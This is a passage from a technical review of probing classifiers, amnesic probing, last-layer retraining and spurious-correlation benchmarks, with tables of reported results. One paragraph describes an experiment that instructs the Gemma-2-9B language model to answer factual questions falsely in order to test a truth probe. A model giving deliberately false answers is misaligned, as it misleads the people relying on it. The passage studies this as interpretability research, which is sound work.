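### Correlates of the label

A probe can succeed by picking up a correlate of the property it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may be identifying words instead, since many words nearly always belong to the same category.

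A probe can do this even when the property itself is easy to decode. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this for max-margin classifiers in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Suppose again that a representation consists of a bird coordinate b and a background coordinate g, but the strength of the bird signal now varies. Some waterbirds are hard to make out and appear on water, with b = 1 and g = 1. Others are easy to make out and appear on land, with b = 3 and g = −1. Landbirds have the same values with the signs reversed.

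A probe that uses only b needs a weight of 1 to give every picture a margin of at least 1. A probe with a weight of ½ on each coordinate also gives every picture a margin of 1. Its squared weights add up to ½ instead of 1, so it is the max-margin solution. This probe classifies every picture correctly, but half of its weight is on the background, even though b alone would have been enough. It therefore gives a score of zero to a hard-to-see waterbird on land, with b = 1 and g = −1.

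The usual control is to break the correlation in the data used to fit and score the probe, as DFR does by balancing the groups. This works only for correlates that someone has labelled. In the skin-lesion experiment, for example, balancing the groups did not stop a new layer from using the difference between pasted patches and real ones.

Shen and colleagues offer an alternative for correlates that are hard to balance. They reverse the probe and predict the representation from known features, such as word identity and grammatical category. Then they leave out one kind of feature and measure how much less of the representation's variance the rest can explain. Grammatical and lexical features each explained some variance that the other could not. As they acknowledge, the method is still observational and can't establish whether the network uses either kind of feature.

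### Removing the information

To find out whether a network uses a property, one can delete it and see what happens to the network's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT in four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the directions it relies on from every representation.
3. Fit a new probe to what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common class.
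4. Pass the altered representations through the rest of the network and measure how well it predicts words.

The experiment included two controls. Deleting any directions can lower accuracy, so the first control removed the same number of random directions. The second supplied the correct value of the deleted property and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop. The table shows some of the results for BERT's last layer, where word-prediction accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

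| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Yet removing that information did not harm BERT's word predictions when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by about a point, and removing them from some middle layers had a larger effect.

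The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because the method deleted 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments, and in two of them random removal did more damage than targeted removal. They then tried a method that removes only one direction per class, the one from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. This gave much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. Removing the directions for 45 parts of speech lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions lowered it only to 93.9%.

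Removal can also make an unused property look important. In the example with b and g, deleting the probe's direction changes the background coordinate from g to (g − b)/2. This is zero for the hard-to-see birds, so a classifier that used only the background would fail on them. Someone who meant to delete information about the bird would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on it. Kumar and colleagues criticize amnesic probing for this reason.

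The opposite mistake is to delete too little. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, examines the common practice of removing only one direction. If a representation contains the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy, removing that copy leaves the second intact. Jiang tested this on small networks that had to track a running state, such as whether a string of bits so far contained an odd number of ones. After one direction was removed, a freshly fitted probe was about as accurate as before in nearly every case. On two of the tasks, the networks lost less than 5% of their accuracy. When many directions were removed, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

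In one run, the network still solved the task after the removal, even though no linear probe could recover the answer. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form, so failing to decode a property doesn't prove that the network doesn't use it. Later layers can also partly compensate for a deletion, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

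### Decodable in one place, influential in another

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares the two properties layer by layer in a vision transformer. This kind of network divides a picture into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each. An extra "class token" collects information from the others, and the final classifier uses only the class token. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count up to ten black squares and rectangles, and it did so perfectly.

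The test for influence was to copy a token from one picture's run into another's and check whether the count changed. In one pair, the first picture showed objects A and B, and the second showed only A. Copying A's token from the first run into the second does not change which objects are shown, since A is in both pictures. The copy had no effect on the count in the early layers, but in the middle layers it changed the answer from one to two.

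| Token | Layers | Can a linear probe decode the count? | Does copying the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Class | Middle | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Class | Final | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

Huang and Chang suggest that the network still uses the object tokens in the middle layers but no longer does by the final layers. In the middle layers, these tokens seem to carry only a rough count. Copying an object's token from a picture of three objects into a picture of that object alone raised the answer to two, but never to three.

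The experiment used only 20 pairs of pictures. Part of the result also follows from the network's design, because object tokens can't affect the output after the last exchange of information between tokens, whatever those object tokens contain. The middle-layer results are more informative because the network could have used either kind of token at that stage.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a single probe. They told Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly about factual statements, and used a known probe direction that separates true statements from false ones. They decomposed this direction with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary, which in this case had 16,384 features.

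They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how much a small change in each would affect the model's answer. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both measures changed the answer for 12.1% of statements. Deleting the 16 most aligned with the probe changed the answer for only 6.8%, even though it shifted the probe's output more than three times as much. Deleting 16 random features changed the answer for 0.7%.

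The title overstates the evidence, because deleting the entire probe direction did affect behaviour, changing 18.1% of the answers. Choosing 16 features by both alignment and activation strength had nearly the same effect, at 17.6%. The experiment therefore shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features matter, at least in the one layer of the one model tested.

How one fits the probe matters too. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse linear regression with a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights. For n examples, the weight on each principal direction of the representation is

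covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

A linear probe fitted without a penalty on its weights can give a huge weight to a direction that hardly varies, because of a tiny chance covariance with the label. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B, then swapped the activations' components along the probe's direction between two people to see whether the predicted decade followed. The squared error was 13.7 for the unpenalized probe, the same as with no swap. It fell to 7.1 with the penalty that worked best, although that probe decoded the birth year less accurately.

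This is compatible with the success of whitening on Waterbirds, which came from removing the preference for high-variance directions, because the aims are different. Emneby and colleagues wanted to find the directions that the network already used, which on Waterbirds include the background. Someone repairing a classifier may do better with a direction to which the old last layer gave little weight, provided that the direction also predicts the label in new pictures.

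### Muting spurious features

Sparse autoencoders can also test what an image classifier uses. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changed a classifier's answer from Tropical Kingbird to Gray Kingbird, a similar species with a grey chest. But *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that suppressing features directly had small effects and did not change the predicted aircraft.

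*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to shortcuts. They trained an autoencoder on a network's final representations and set to zero the 1% of the autoencoder's features that correlated most with the spurious feature. They then converted the result back into a representation and passed it to the network's original last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 200 labelled images per group.

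| Dataset and network | Original | Spurious features muted, old last layer | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 50.3% | 57.0% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

With only 25 labelled images per group, muting still gave 74.9% on skin lesions with ResNet-50, while DFR fell to 20.6%. Muting needs fewer labels because it only has to identify the spurious features, whereas DFR has to fit a whole classifier.

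DFR discards the old last layer, so its success does not show whether that layer gave the core feature any useful weight. Muting keeps the old weights, so they must already have been able to classify many minority examples once the spurious evidence was gone. On AlexNet, DFR did better than muting by about seven points, perhaps because the old weights made less use of the core feature or because the autoencoder did not separate the two features well. Accuracy also stayed roughly level until more than 70% of the autoencoder's features were muted, which is a little odd, but many of those features may have had little to do with the classification.

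### Which doubts apply to last-layer retraining

Last-layer retraining shows that information about the core feature is linearly available. If the original last layer ignored that information, the diagnosis of a failure of feature use still holds, because giving a feature no weight is the extreme case of giving it too little. A more serious objection is that the probe may succeed because of generic activations or unlabelled correlates. In the first case, training on the biased data may have taught the network nothing about birds. In the second, the repaired classifier may fail again when the correlation breaks.

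On Waterbirds, both the grey-background test and the error rates on ordinary pictures are good evidence that the old layer used the core feature.

The Dominoes network trained on cars and trucks at 99% correlation, by contrast, misclassified its entire worst group. Its original last layer may have given the vehicles a small weight that the digit always overwhelmed, or no useful weight. Muting the digit while keeping that layer would help distinguish these possibilities, which last-layer retraining can't do.

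## Where the core features come from and what determines their quality

A network with high accuracy after last-layer retraining may have learned its core features from the biased training data or already had them from pretraining. To find out which, Izmailov and colleagues changed one aspect of training at a time and compared the networks' features by their worst-group accuracy after DFR (the DFR score).

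They added two datasets whose images look nothing like ImageNet photographs. FMOW consists of satellite images that a network has to sort into 62 kinds of building or land use, and the spurious feature is the region of the world. CXR-14 is another set of chest X-rays, in which the network has to detect collapsed lungs and the spurious feature is the presence of a chest drain.

### ERM against group DRO

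If group DRO does better on minority groups because it learns better core features, its advantage should remain after DFR retrains the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after DFR. Each group DRO network is the training checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM after DFR | Group DRO | Group DRO after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
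| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO is 22 points ahead of ERM before DFR and one point behind after it. Weighting the classes or groups equally during training gave similar results, and no method beat ERM by more than about two points after DFR replaced the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO mainly improves how the model weights its features. The near-tie is more convincing because they tuned group DRO, but not ERM, for worst-group accuracy.

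Networks that continued group DRO training to the end show the same pattern. Their worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 66.3%, but DFR brought it back up to 90.4%. The core feature was still in the representation, so most of the deterioration was in how the features were weighted.

However, DFR measures feature quality imprecisely. On CivilComments, it lowered group DRO's accuracy by three points, so the last layer it discarded was better than the one it fitted. Differences of that size between DFR scores are therefore weak evidence of differences in the features.

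Equal scores also don't mean the two methods learned the same features. Group DRO trains every layer, so it could have shrunk the background's variance in the representation. The last layer would then rely less on the background, even though the bird would be no easier to decode. Some of the better weighting may therefore happen in the feature extractor rather than in the last layer.

### What pretraining supplied

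ERM and group DRO started from the same pretrained networks, which may be another reason for their similar scores. Izmailov and colleagues ran DFR on those networks before they were trained on the benchmark, to see how well they already represented the core features.

An ImageNet ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2%. After training on Waterbirds, it reached 92.9% according to Kirichenko and colleagues, or 91.1% in the table above. The gain was smaller for ConvNext Large, a newer convolutional network, which went from 94% to 94.3%. That network was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger collection whose classes include many of the bird species in Waterbirds.

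This makes Waterbirds weak evidence that networks learn core features under a spurious correlation. The DFR score would have been high even if ERM had taught the extractor nothing about birds, as long as training did not destroy the features it already had. The earlier experiment without minority images also looks weaker now. Its extractor reached 89.9%, less than two points above one trained on no Waterbirds images, although the two experiments fitted the last layer to different images. Waterbirds does show that ERM preserves useful features while the network's output comes to depend on the background.

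*Freeze then Train* (2022) found that, on Dominoes images, ERM made the features worse than the pretrained ones when the core feature was a noisier predictor of the label than the spurious one.

Izmailov and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random weights, and it performed poorly even after DFR. This doesn't show that the correlation prevented it from learning about birds, because a network of that size might have failed on 4,795 training images even without the correlation. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. Some later work, such as *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), chooses Waterbirds and other benchmarks because they are relatively close to the pretraining data. That paper studies strong models trained on a weaker model's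 labels and keeps every pretrained extractor frozen.

Training on the target data helped more on CelebA, satellite images and X-rays, where it improved the DFR score of every network tested. On CelebA, the best extractor scored 88.3% without this training (ConvNext XLarge) and 92.2% with it. A randomly initialized ResNet-50 still did worse than pretrained ones on CelebA, but by much less than on Waterbirds. CelebA is therefore better evidence than Waterbirds that ERM can learn a core feature while the spurious correlation is present. CelebA also has 34 times as many training images, and hair colour is probably easier to learn than the difference between a gull and a crow.

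On CelebA, a probe decoded gender less accurately from many of the networks' representations as training went on, even though the networks' outputs came to depend on gender. Networks trained this way misclassify more than half of the blond men.

The satellite and X-ray datasets depend less on ImageNet features, and the randomly initialized ResNet-50 did poorly on satellite images too. But these datasets are less clean tests of spurious correlation. The groups in FMOW, the satellite dataset, are regions, and a network does badly on Africa mainly because only 2% of the training images come from there. DFR also fits its last layer to images from the same later years as the test images, so part of its ten-point gain may come from adapting to newer images. The X-ray dataset has no known healthy patients with drains, so a network that treats a drain as a sign of disease has no such patients to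 misclassify. DFR raised the worst-group AUROC on this dataset only from 0.688 to 0.716.

The MultiNLI results most clearly separate the effects of pretraining from those of training. In the table, the first row is a BERT that started from random weights, and DeBERTa is a newer language model than BERT. MultiNLI has three classes, so chance is 33%.

| Network | DFR score before training on MultiNLI | DFR score after | Own output, worst group | Own output, average |
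|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, random weights | not reported | 45.4% | 26.0% | 59.1% |
| BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% | 66.1% | 82.3% |
| BERT-Large | 34.4% | 76.6% | 70.6% | 84.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 82.3% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% | 81.2% | 90.2% |

For BERT-Base, pretraining without MultiNLI gives 37.4%, MultiNLI without pretraining gives 45.4%, and the two together give 73.8%. Neither is enough alone, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the features each contributed. Pretraining evidently supplies something that a linear classifier can't use directly but that later training can build on. The same may be true of images. If so, the DFR score of a pretrained extractor that hasn't been fine-tuned understates pretraining's contribution.

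A probe of the randomly initialized network detected negation words, the spurious feature, with 94.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 83.6% for the pretrained BERT-Base. The randomly initialized network seems to have learned the shortcut and little else, though its average accuracy of 59.1% means that it had not learned the task well for the majority either.

### Stronger networks have better features

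Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on the satellite images and X-rays, varying the architecture and the pretraining. On every dataset except the X-rays, the DFR score rose roughly linearly with average accuracy on data that has the usual correlation, so networks that were better at the ordinary task tended to have better core features.

Worst-group accuracy before DFR was much less predictable from average accuracy. Many of the Waterbirds networks scored around 20% on their worst group regardless of their average. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy before DFR, at 51%, but its average accuracy of 95.45% was below ConvNext XLarge's 96.2%. Choosing a network by its worst-group accuracy before DFR may therefore favor one with a better last layer but worse features.

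Architecture mattered less than an earlier study by Ghosal and colleagues had suggested. That study credited vision transformers with greater robustness after one pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 89.3% on the worst group of Waterbirds without DFR. ConvNext Large, which is not a transformer, reached 88.9% with similar pretraining. With DFR, this version of ConvNext Large scored 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Both scores were records at the time, and its feature extractor had been trained on each benchmark with plain ERM. Whether a model was pretrained mattered more than how. When ResNet-50 was pretrained on the original ImageNet, training on the class labels worked best, but three methods that ignore the labels came close.

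The MultiNLI results indicate that some of BERT's remaining errors after DFR come from poor features rather than the difficulty of the task, which the benchmark scores alone could not show. DeBERTa-Large cuts the worst-group error after DFR from 26.2% to 15.2%, so a better representation could have avoided at least eleven points of BERT-Base's error. DFR also helps the stronger network less, adding 3.6 points to DeBERTa-Large compared with 7.7 to BERT-Base.

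Later work on pretrained models seems at first to contradict this. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) propose as a rule of thumb that pretraining helps networks cope with unfamiliar kinds of input but not with biases in the training data. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a network's accuracy on shifted data exceeds that expected of a network trained from scratch with the same accuracy on unshifted data. In one test, they tinted ImageNet pictures so that the tint matched the class in training but not in testing. Pretrained vision transformers had almost no effective robustness to this change, but they had a good deal when the test pictures were upside down or had a tint never used in training.

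Logistic regression shows why this might happen. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs. Training can therefore alter the weights only in directions that the training inputs span, and in all other directions they keep their initial values:

final weights = (a part fixed by the training data) + (the part of the initial weights orthogonal to the training inputs)

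An input within the span of the training data gets the same score whatever the starting point, so pretraining can only affect inputs that contain something new. A waterbird on land contains nothing new, because the training set has both waterbirds and land. The theorem assumes that the training loss has a minimum, which rules out data that the classifier can separate perfectly. It also doesn't cover feature learning, because a linear model has no layers that could learn features.

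The conflict with Izmailov and colleagues comes mostly from how the two groups measure the benefit of pretraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the network as fine-tuned on biased data and subtract the improvement that its higher ordinary accuracy would predict. Izmailov and colleagues replace the last layer before testing and count the whole improvement. Pretraining can give a network much better features without stopping its last layer from using the tint. Consistent with this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained network on just 64 CelebA pictures, chosen to remove the bias, made it more robust than fine-tuning on the entire dataset.

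*The Group Robustness is in the Details* reached a similar conclusion by testing increasingly large versions of ConvNeXt-V2, Swin (a vision transformer) and BERT. Worst-group accuracy generally improved with size, but only with suitable class balancing. Even after balancing, the minority group's representations within a class varied more along their main direction than the majority's did, so better pretraining may not produce equally consistent features for both groups.

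### Weight decay, augmentation and length of training

Sagawa and colleagues needed unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to make group DRO work. Izmailov and colleagues found that weight decay was mostly unnecessary for learning core features under ERM. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR, about five points below the best setting, but the highest DFR score. Some weight decay seemed to produce better features only on satellite images.

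On MultiNLI, too much of it did real damage. The units of strength below are specific to AdamW, the optimizer they used for text.

| Weight decay | DFR score | Own output, worst group | Probe for negation, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8% | 66.1% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 74.6% | 63.2% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 43.0% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 39.9% | 23.4% | 66.0% |

As the penalty rose from 0 to 3, the spurious feature became easier to decode, while the core feature held steady at first and then became harder to decode. At 10, both were much harder to decode. Too strong a penalty may keep the network from learning much besides the simplest predictor, and a still stronger one may keep it from learning even that.

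Data augmentation, which alters the training pictures at random, had modest effects that depended on the dataset. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of a picture, did best on all four image datasets, but a network trained without augmentation was competitive on all of them except the X-rays. MixUp blends two different pictures and their labels. It helped on Waterbirds and CelebA but lowered the DFR score on satellite images from 42% to 30%, perhaps because blended satellite images are too hard to make out.

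Random Erasing, which covers a random rectangle of the image, hurt performance on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the rectangle often hides the whole bird but rarely the whole background, so it pushes the network toward the background. Their supporting evidence is weak, because a probe for the background scored 91.8% with Random Erasing and 91.4% without augmentation, a gap smaller than the half-point variation between runs without augmentation.

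Five passes through the data were enough to reach a nearly optimal DFR score on every dataset. Further ERM training changed that score little, even when it lowered the worst-group accuracy measured before DFR. This is expected on Waterbirds, where the features were already nearly as good before the first pass.

### Adam, SGD and Muon

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, may matter more when a network has to learn its features from scratch. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. A network trained with Adam may therefore learn a feature that produces only weak gradients, whereas SGD would concentrate on the feature that produces the strongest gradients.

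*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a two-layer network. In its data, one class forms a cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The horizontal position alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses the vertical position too. Gradient descent aligns every hidden unit with the horizontal axis, which produces a straight boundary. A simplified version of Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, aligns about half of the units diagonally, so the network uses both coordinates. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss.

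They then trained randomly initialized networks on the Dominoes images of cars and trucks. The table shows worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer on balanced data.

| Network | Digit matches label | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 60.4% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 95% | 59.3% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 99% | 47.6% | 69.1% |

Adam's features were 11 to 23 points better than SGD's. But Kirichenko and colleagues' probes on the same kind of images had reached 90% and 81% with a small ResNet-20, so other training settings can matter about as much as the choice of optimizer. Vasudeva and colleagues used one starting learning rate per optimizer here, 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam, and SGD might have done better with a higher rate.

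A second experiment is fairer in that respect because it included a search over learning rates. The inputs were strings of 50 values, each +1 or −1. The label was a complicated function of eight of these values (the core function), and one other value matched the label 90% of the time. After last-layer retraining, the correlation between the classifier's answers and the core function was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam, where 1 is perfect. With three other ways of setting the initial weights, the gap was smaller (0.08 to 0.14), but Adam still scored higher each time.

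On the standard benchmarks, Vasudeva and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only for the networks' own outputs, so these results don't isolate the quality of the features. Adam's lead over SGD was within the variation between runs on Waterbirds (73.4% against 72.0%) and CelebA (68.2% against 67.6%), where the networks had ImageNet pretraining. The lead was large on MultiNLI (67.2% against 54.4%) and CivilComments (69.6% against 43.7%). On CivilComments, SGD was also eleven points worse on average over the groups, so it may simply have trained BERT badly.

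Learning many features at once is not always an advantage. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix and gives every direction of the update equal strength. The networks were trained on handwritten digits with an extra pixel whose position indicated the label, then tested on digits without it. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam because it learned the digit first and the pixel later, while Muon learned both together. As the pixel became brighter, SGD learned it first and Muon did better. If this explanation is right, Adam succeeds on Dominoes because the shortcut there, the digit, is much stronger than the core feature. A weaker shortcut could reverse the optimizers' ranking.

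Muon may still be useful for pretraining. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, pretrained image networks on ImageNet and found that linear classifiers did better on new tasks when they used frozen Muon features than when they used Adam or SGD features. They tested transfer and corrupted inputs, but not spurious correlations. The result could carry over to the spurious-correlation benchmarks, because pretraining matters so much there, but these tests alone don't show that it does.

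### Large learning rates

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained several kinds of network on coloured digits, digits paired with photographs, and similar data. As long as training remained stable, higher learning rates gave higher accuracy on test sets without the spurious correlation. The effect also appeared with the Adam optimizer, and in a pretrained Swin transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds.

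In their explanation, the network relies on the spurious feature early in training and gets the minority examples wrong. A large learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it soon makes these wrong predictions with high confidence. Suppose 2.5% of the examples are in the minority, and the network gives every majority example a margin of m and every minority example a margin of −m. The logistic loss is then log(1 + e^(−m)) for each majority example and log(1 + e^m) for each minority example. The minority accounts for about 10% of the total loss at m = 1 and about 95% at m = 5. When the margin is large, training works almost as if the minority examples had been given more weight, and it pushes the network off the spurious feature before the network has memorized those examples.

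In the experiments, accuracy on data without the spurious correlation closely tracked the largest share of the loss that came from minority examples at any point in training. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the learning rate could affect accuracy and the loss share separately.

It is less clear that large learning rates produce better core features in the sense of this section. Barsbey and colleagues found that individual units in the representation responded more selectively to one class at higher learning rates. But a linear probe can combine many weakly selective units, so the core feature may have been just as decodable at low rates. In Kirichenko and colleagues' runs on Waterbirds, the learning rate and other training settings affected the DFR score far less than they affected worst-group accuracy before DFR. Those networks started with ImageNet features,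 though, and a network that has to learn its core features from the biased data could depend much more on the learning rate.

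## A linear model in which training learns both features and mixes them

The experiments on pretraining and optimizers measure how good the core features are after training, but not which properties of the data make them better or worse. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang answer that question for a network simple enough to analyse exactly. In their model, training learns the core and spurious features together, in proportions that depend on how noisy each one is. If the core feature is noisier, even a new last layer may not separate them.

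### Two noisy clues to the label

The simplest version of the model has one number for each feature. Write x_c for the core feature, x_s for the spurious feature and y for the label, which is also a number here. In the training data,

y = x_c + e_c

x_s = y + e_s

The core noise e_c and the spurious noise e_s are random variables with mean zero and variances η_c² and η_s², independent of each other and of x_c. Core noise covers anything that stops the core feature from determining the label, such as labelling errors. Spurious noise covers the exceptions to the spurious correlation. For Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues put the core noise at 0% and the spurious noise at 5%, the share of images in which the background contradicts the label. In the test data, the spurious feature is unrelated to the label and consists only of noise, so x_s = e_s.

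The network has two linear layers. The first layer, the feature extractor, computes weighted sums of the inputs, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs. Training minimizes half the average squared error.

### Why training uses both

Suppose the trained network's output is a·x_c + s·x_s. Substituting the two equations shows how far it is from the label:

a·x_c + s·x_s − y = (a + s − 1)·x_c − (1 − s)·e_c + s·e_s

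The three terms are independent, so their average squares add up. The first term vanishes when the two weights sum to 1. The loss is then

½ · (a²η_c² + (1 − a)²η_s²)

and it is lowest when the core feature has the weight

α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

and the spurious feature has the remaining 1 − α. Each feature is a noisy reading of the label, and averaging two readings with independent errors is more accurate than trusting either one. The cleaner reading gets more weight, but the other still gets some unless the cleaner one is perfect. This is why a network can keep learning the core feature even when the spurious feature predicts the training labels better.

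The model extends an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which the spurious noise has variance 1 and the variance of the core noise differs between training environments. Regression on both features gives the core feature a weight of 0.09 when the core noise has variance 10, and 0.05 when it has variance 20. Regression on the core feature alone gives it a weight of 1 in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues used this contrast to argue for invariant risk minimization, whereas Ye and colleagues asked how well a new last layer can use the mixed features.

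### What retraining can recover

The answer is easiest to see when the network has learned only one feature, the mixture α·x_c + (1 − α)·x_s. On test data the spurious part no longer carries any information about the label, so the old output contains only a fraction α of the core signal. A new last layer can multiply the mixture by a number b, but this also multiplies the spurious noise. If x_c has variance 1, the test error is

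½ · (η_c² + (bα − 1)² + b²(1 − α)²η_s²)

The first term is core noise, which no predictor can remove. The second is the part of the core signal that is still missing or overshot, and the third is noise from the spurious feature. Retraining sets b to minimize the total. The table shows the result for two cases with the noise levels swapped.

| | Core feature cleaner | Spurious feature cleaner |
|---|---|---|
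| Core noise η_c | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Spurious noise η_s | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Core weight α | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Training loss | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| Test error before retraining | 0.010 | 0.45 |
| Best multiplier b | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Test error after retraining | 0.0056 | 0.27 |
| Lowest possible test error | 0.005 | 0.045 |

In the first case, the mixture already consists mostly of the core feature. Scaling it up by 10% restores the signal and adds almost no noise, so retraining gets within about 11% of the optimum.

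In the second case, restoring the whole signal would require a multiplier of 10, which would also raise the weight on the spurious noise from 0.9 to 9 and leave the error at 0.45. The best multiplier recovers 55% of the signal and leaves an error six times the lowest possible. Always predicting zero would give an error of 0.545, so retraining removes only about half of that error. The training loss is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

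The second network shares features of both kinds of failure. It is a failure of feature learning because any last layer on top of its one feature does badly. But the extractor did learn the core feature and gave it too little weight, which is what the last layer does in a failure of feature use. If the extractor had kept x_c and x_s as separate features and the last layer had given them weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the network would have made exactly the same predictions, and retraining would have repaired it completely. This hypothetical network differs from the second only in which layer mixes the features. The boundary between the two cases in the table isn't sharp either. When both noise variances are 0.05, the error after retraining is about twice the optimum.

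### The two bounds

Ye and colleagues prove more general versions of both cases, in which the core feature has many dimensions and the network learns many features. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the test error after retraining is at most

(1 + η_c²/η_s²) · η_c²/2

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time. Since η_c²/2 is the optimum, retraining at worst doubles the lowest possible error. The bound is what one gets by choosing b = 1/α, which restores the whole core signal and multiplies the spurious noise by (1 − α)/α, or η_c²/η_s². The proof assumes unlimited data, infinitely small training steps, and combined weights that never shrink to zero during training.

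If the core noise is larger, the error after long training is at least the optimum times

1 + (η_c² / 2η_s²) · min(1, 1 / (2η_s² · ‖Σ⁻¹‖ · ‖W₁†‖²))

Σ is the covariance of the core inputs, W₁ holds the first layer's weights on those inputs, and † marks a generalized inverse. The second entry in the minimum becomes small when some of the learned features contain very little of the core signal. Ye and colleagues summarize the result by saying that the error can be η_c²/η_s² times the optimum, but it can't grow without limit, because the new last layer can always give its inputs zero weight. In the one-feature example with η_c = 0.3, removing all the spurious noise brings the retrained error to 0.545, about 12 times the optimum.

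The lower bound also assumes that W₁ has full column rank, so only one combination of the learned features reproduces the core signal exactly, and that combination includes a fixed amount of the spurious feature. If the network in the example had learned a second mixture with different proportions, a new last layer could have combined the two to cancel the spurious feature and recover x_c perfectly.

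### When training makes pretrained features worse

To test the theory, Ye and colleagues used the Dominoes images that pair a car or truck with a digit. They flipped a share of the photographs' labels and, independently, a share of the digits' labels, then joined photographs and digits whose labels agreed. The shares ranged from 0% to 20%, giving 25 combinations. They started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and compared linear probes on its features before and after ERM training. They fitted both probes to noisy labels in data where the digits no longer predicted the label, and scored them against the true labels.

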